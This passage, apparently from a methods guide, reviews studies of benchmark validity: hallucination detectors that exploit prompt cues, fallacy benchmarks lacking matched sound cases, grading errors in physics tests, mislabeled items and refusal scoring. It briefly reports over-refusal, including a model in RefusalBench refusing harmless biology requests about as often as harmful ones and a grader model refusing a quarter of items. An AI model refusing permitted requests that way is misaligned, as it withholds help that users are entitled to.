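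In four of the collections, each question comes with a correct answer and a hallucinated one, and both appear in the model's prompt. ChatGPT wrote the pairs in HaluEval, one of these four. The other two collections, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contain answers that a model wrote freely. Human experts labeled the RAGTruth answers, and an automatic judge labeled those in HaluBench.

As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a simple program that compares the words in the answers and has no access to internal states. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect, for this program and five of the methods.

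| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word comparison only | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| Answer expectation | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Scores on HaluEval range from 0.43 to 1.00 across the 22 methods, with DRIFT far ahead of SAPLMA, but the two are tied on HaluBench. When the researchers reran DRIFT on HaluEval with answers the model wrote itself, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, so most of its apparent performance came from how HaluEval presents the answers.

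The word comparison has an unfair advantage because it uses the correct answer. Its score of 0.98 shows that the prompt contains enough information to solve the task without detecting hallucinations, but not that every detector uses that information. Fifteen of the 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on HaluEval, so they failed even with the correct answer in the prompt.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu then applied a stricter check to results above 0.85. A result passed if its confidence interval stayed above 0.80 and it beat the word comparison by more than 0.05. Only three passed, all on HaluBench: DRIFT, answer expectation, and a combination of four methods. The published check leaves out SAPLMA, which would probably have passed too. On RAGTruth, most methods were no better than guessing, which would usually score between 0.45 and 0.55 on its 500 cases.

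The evidence about which detectors work is less reliable than the evidence against HaluEval. The paper's text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods on RAGTruth, but its main table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. DRIFT's result on MedHallu, a medical collection, is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. HaluBench also has surface cues, since the word comparison reaches 0.77 there.

### Recognizing a type of argument without judging it

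Citing a talk-show host as an expert on climate change is a fallacy known as appeal to authority. A reasonable argument that cites a climatologist follows the same pattern, or *scheme*, so a fallacy detector has to determine whether the person cited is a real expert.

Fallacy benchmarks rarely test this judgment. They contain several types of fallacy and a class called "none" for everything else. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) had two annotators examine 183 items from the "none" classes of four benchmarks. Only three were sound arguments that used the scheme of one of the fallacies. A detector could therefore flag every appeal to an expert and still have a low false-positive rate.

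Singh and colleagues had a language model write the missing cases. For each fallacious argument, it wrote two new arguments on the same topic, similar in length and style. The *matched* argument uses the same scheme correctly, for example by citing a real expert. The *wrong-scheme* argument uses a different scheme and controls for anything odd about machine-written text.

A small classifier trained on CoCoLoFa, a benchmark of comments on news articles, flagged 16.6% of that benchmark's own "none" items as fallacious, but 58.9% of the matched arguments. It labeled the wrong-scheme arguments with the fallacy for the scheme they used 85.9% of the time, and with the original argument's fallacy 0.4% of the time. So it had learned to recognize schemes, whether or not the argument misused them.

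Labeling errors explain little of this. Three annotators judged 67 of 72 matched arguments to be valid, and the classifier flagged 30 of the 53 valid ones from CoCoLoFa. The researchers also found 13 human-written matched arguments in the existing benchmarks. The classifier flagged seven of them, compared with 21 of 110 genuine arguments that used none of the relevant schemes.

The choice of sound cases also changes which detector looks best:

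| Detector | False positives on CoCoLoFa's "none" items | False positives on matched arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |

The trained classifier has the fewest false positives on the benchmark's own items but the second most on the matched ones. It has an advantage on the benchmark because it was trained on items of the same kind.

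The evidence against the three language models is weaker. They produced these results when prompted to name the type of fallacy. When prompted only to say whether the argument was fallacious, all three flagged fewer of the matched arguments than of the benchmark's "none" items. The wording of the question therefore caused much of the problem, and a builder should use the question the detector will answer in practice.

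The greenhouse benchmark needs matched cases too. In a sound version of the plan, the fertilized plants might start along the sunny south wall, but the grower would swap the two groups every few days so that both get the same light. A model that flags any mention of a sunny wall would get the original plan right and this one wrong.

### What a matched sound case adds

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether models notice faulty requests for recommendations. In one sound request, a shopper asks which of two pairs of knee pads has the lower catalog price. The faulty version asks which pair is on a flash sale at a nearby store, something the model can't tell from the catalog.

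The main benchmark contains 4,623 faulty requests and no sound ones, so it can't measure false alarms. To measure them, Chen and colleagues gave 11 models 400 pairs of sound and faulty requests, which produced 4,400 answers to each kind. The models objected to 2,176 of the faulty requests (49.45%) and 24 of the sound ones (0.55%).

Pairs also allow a stricter score, the share of pairs in which a model flags the faulty version and accepts the sound one. If a model flags requests at random with probability q, its expected paired score is:

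paired score = q × (1 − q)

This reaches its maximum of 25% when q is one half, and a model that flags everything scores 0. The 11 models scored 49.05%, so indiscriminate flagging can't explain their detections.

The 0.55% false-alarm rate is an average over all the models. If one model had raised all 24 false alarms, its rate would be 6%. The generator also wrote the sound requests to be fully answerable, so real customers' vaguer requests would probably cause more false alarms.

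Matched cases can still have unfair labels. In one example, a buyer wants a weight bench for heavy lifting. One bench has a listed limit of 600 pounds and the other has no listed limit. The faulty version leaves out the buyer's requirement of 500 pounds, so the model is supposed to notice that it can't choose. Many buyers would be happy with a recommendation for the bench with the 600-pound limit, but a model that simply recommends it gets no credit. Across the whole benchmark, models detected only 10.0% of the requests with missing information, and some of the misses may be reasonable answers.

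### Spread from answer formats

Scoring programs can create large gaps between models that are about equally good. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. On PHYBench, the original program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. The next table gives scores before and after the researchers corrected the scoring and repaired or removed flawed questions.

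| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 39.5% → 87.6% | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% | 20.0 → 2.6 points |
| CritPt | 28.6% → 78.2% | 32.3% → 87.5% | 17.7% → 54.6% | 14.6 → 32.9 points |

The original PHYBench scores would have ranked GPT-5.6 Sol last by a wide margin, but nearly all of the spread disappeared after the corrections. GPT-5.6 Sol's new first place is weak evidence that it is the best model. The physicists reviewed only PHYBench questions that it had repeatedly failed, so removing the flawed ones helped it in particular, and 2.6 points is a small gap on 87 questions.

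On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the corrections more than doubled the range of scores, so bad scoring can also hide differences between models. Some of that range comes from Gemini answering without the software tools that the other two models had.

### Refusals and wrong labels

Models sometimes decline to answer, and the scoring rule determines how refusals affect their scores. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts every refusal as wrong so that skipping hard questions can't raise a model's score. Under this rule, a model that declines a quarter of the questions and gets 95% of the rest right scores 71%. That may be fair for a licensing exam, but it understates the model's medical knowledge.

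*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade text, found that one model refused a quarter of the items on one task while another refused none. Software that records these refusals as unreadable answers would report a formatting problem that doesn't exist. Publishing the refusal rate separately is safer.

Refusal rates can mislead too. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology requests, Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model, but it refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate.

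Wrong labels are more common among the items that models fail. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this by running 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a large image collection, after people had rechecked the labels. About 11% of all the labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the photographs that every classifier failed. Only 11% of the photographs that every classifier failed showed a single, correctly labeled object, which is the kind of hard item that benchmark builders look for.

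Human review can limit the number of wrong labels. ImageNet-A also consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong, but people then selected the clear ones, and an annotator found wrong labels on only about 10%. Wrong labels can also have little effect on rankings. When Guo used corrected labels to rescore models on half of ImageNet-Hard, another such benchmark, the top ten models moved by at most two places.

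*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers tests of what a word means in context, points out that a few percent of wrong labels can decide the order of systems that score within a point of each other. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing flawed tasks changed the rankings on public agent leaderboards.

### Tests that measure a different ability

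Even with correct labels and fair scoring, a benchmark may measure something other than its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* checked for this by testing 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using a method from psychology. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly, and tests of different abilities should agree less.

The researchers first removed eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Four failed the saturation screen described earlier. The other four passed it but ranked models differently from HELM, an established collection of results. This comparison was crude because HELM and the study had only three models in common, but the models' answers confirmed that format was the problem.

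The instructions for bAbI, one of these four, limited answers to a single word, even though the correct answer to 52 of its 1,000 questions was a route with two steps, such as "west north". 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong. On Dyck, Llama 2 70B produced no answer that the program could score. A builder who checked only the spread of scores would have kept both tests.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the clearest mismatch was the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to the reasoning benchmarks' rankings than to those of the other bias benchmarks. Its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks was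 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

Tests of knowledge often agreed with tests of reasoning as closely as tests of the same ability agreed with each other. This could be because a model that is better overall tends to do better on everything. Safety tests with the same label often agreed poorly with each other, but a label such as "bias" can cover several behaviors.

The study also found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared ability did. This evidence is less convincing than the BBQ result because nearly all the tests in the comparison that used a model as a judge measured refusal, so it's hard to separate the effect of format from that of ability.

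A single benchmark can mix abilities too. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM's safety tests. Three were saturated, and a single ability couldn't explain the results on the fourth. Similarly, averaging refusal and language tests in SSP-Bench produced a misleading ranking.

### How to check a new benchmark

A builder can look for most of these problems in four steps:

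1. **Try to solve the test from surface text alone.** Train a simple program on word counts and length, using half of the plans, and test it on the rest. With 100 plans in the second half, guessing usually gives 40% to 60%, so a score of 70% is a warning. *JudgeSense* recommends publishing such a baseline before any model's score. In building that benchmark, the researchers had found that their rotation of prompt templates matched the correct answers exactly, so the template gave the answer away. A high baseline isn't always an artefact, because some words, such as "no control group", describe the flaw itself.

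2. **Give every faulty case a matched sound one.** Both should go through the same process. If the builder edits only the faulty plans, models may learn to spot edited text, so the sound plans need harmless edits of similar size. The results should include the paired score as well as the detection and false-positive rates.

3. **Have experts review the items that strong models fail.** Of the 308 apparent errors that Ansari and colleagues audited, 194 came from flawed questions or answers and 95 from bad grading. Only 19 were real mistakes by the model. Human reviewers of Tampered ML likewise rejected more of the pairs that strong models had failed. The review should cover failures by several models, so that corrections don't favor one of them, and a random sample of items that the models passed. Statistical flags can help choose items for review. In Land and Bikel's study, 81% of flagged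 items were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

4. **Compare the ranking with an independent test of the same ability.** The other test should use a different format, because two tests can agree merely by sharing one. The builder should also include a test of general reasoning, to see whether the new test agrees with that even more. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* published its models' answers, so a builder can run some of the same models on a new test and reuse the existing results. Small panels give weak evidence. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level.

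A benchmark can pass all four checks and still contain an artefact that a simple program misses, or share a flaw with the test it is compared with.

### A saturated test as a minimum requirement

A valid test that no longer ranks models can still check whether they meet a required level. For example, the models accepted 99.45% of the sound requests in *RPCBench*, which leaves almost no room to compare models. A store that uses a model to recommend products would still want to test every new version on such requests, because a version that objected to 10% of ordinary questions would annoy many customers.

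The number of items a benchmark needs depends on the required level of performance. Suppose a laboratory wants to be 95% confident that a model catches at least 95% of flaws. A model with a true detection rate of exactly 95% would catch all of n flaws with probability 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so the laboratory needs 59 faulty plans, and the model has to find the flaw in all of them. If the laboratory allows one miss, it needs 93 plans. The example benchmark has only 50 faulty plans, so even a perfect score would not meet this standard. Showing with the same confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 5% takes the same number of sound plans.

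To confirm that the test isn't too easy, the laboratory should also run it on a model that it knows to be inadequate.

Passing doesn't show which of two models is better or how far either one exceeds the required level. A pass also applies only to the kinds of faults in the test, as the contrast between planted and natural flaws in SoundnessBench showed.

Success on short problems with known answers is also weak evidence of ability on longer, open-ended work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92% on the corrected version of UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems. When Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents, the agents didn't fully solve any of them.
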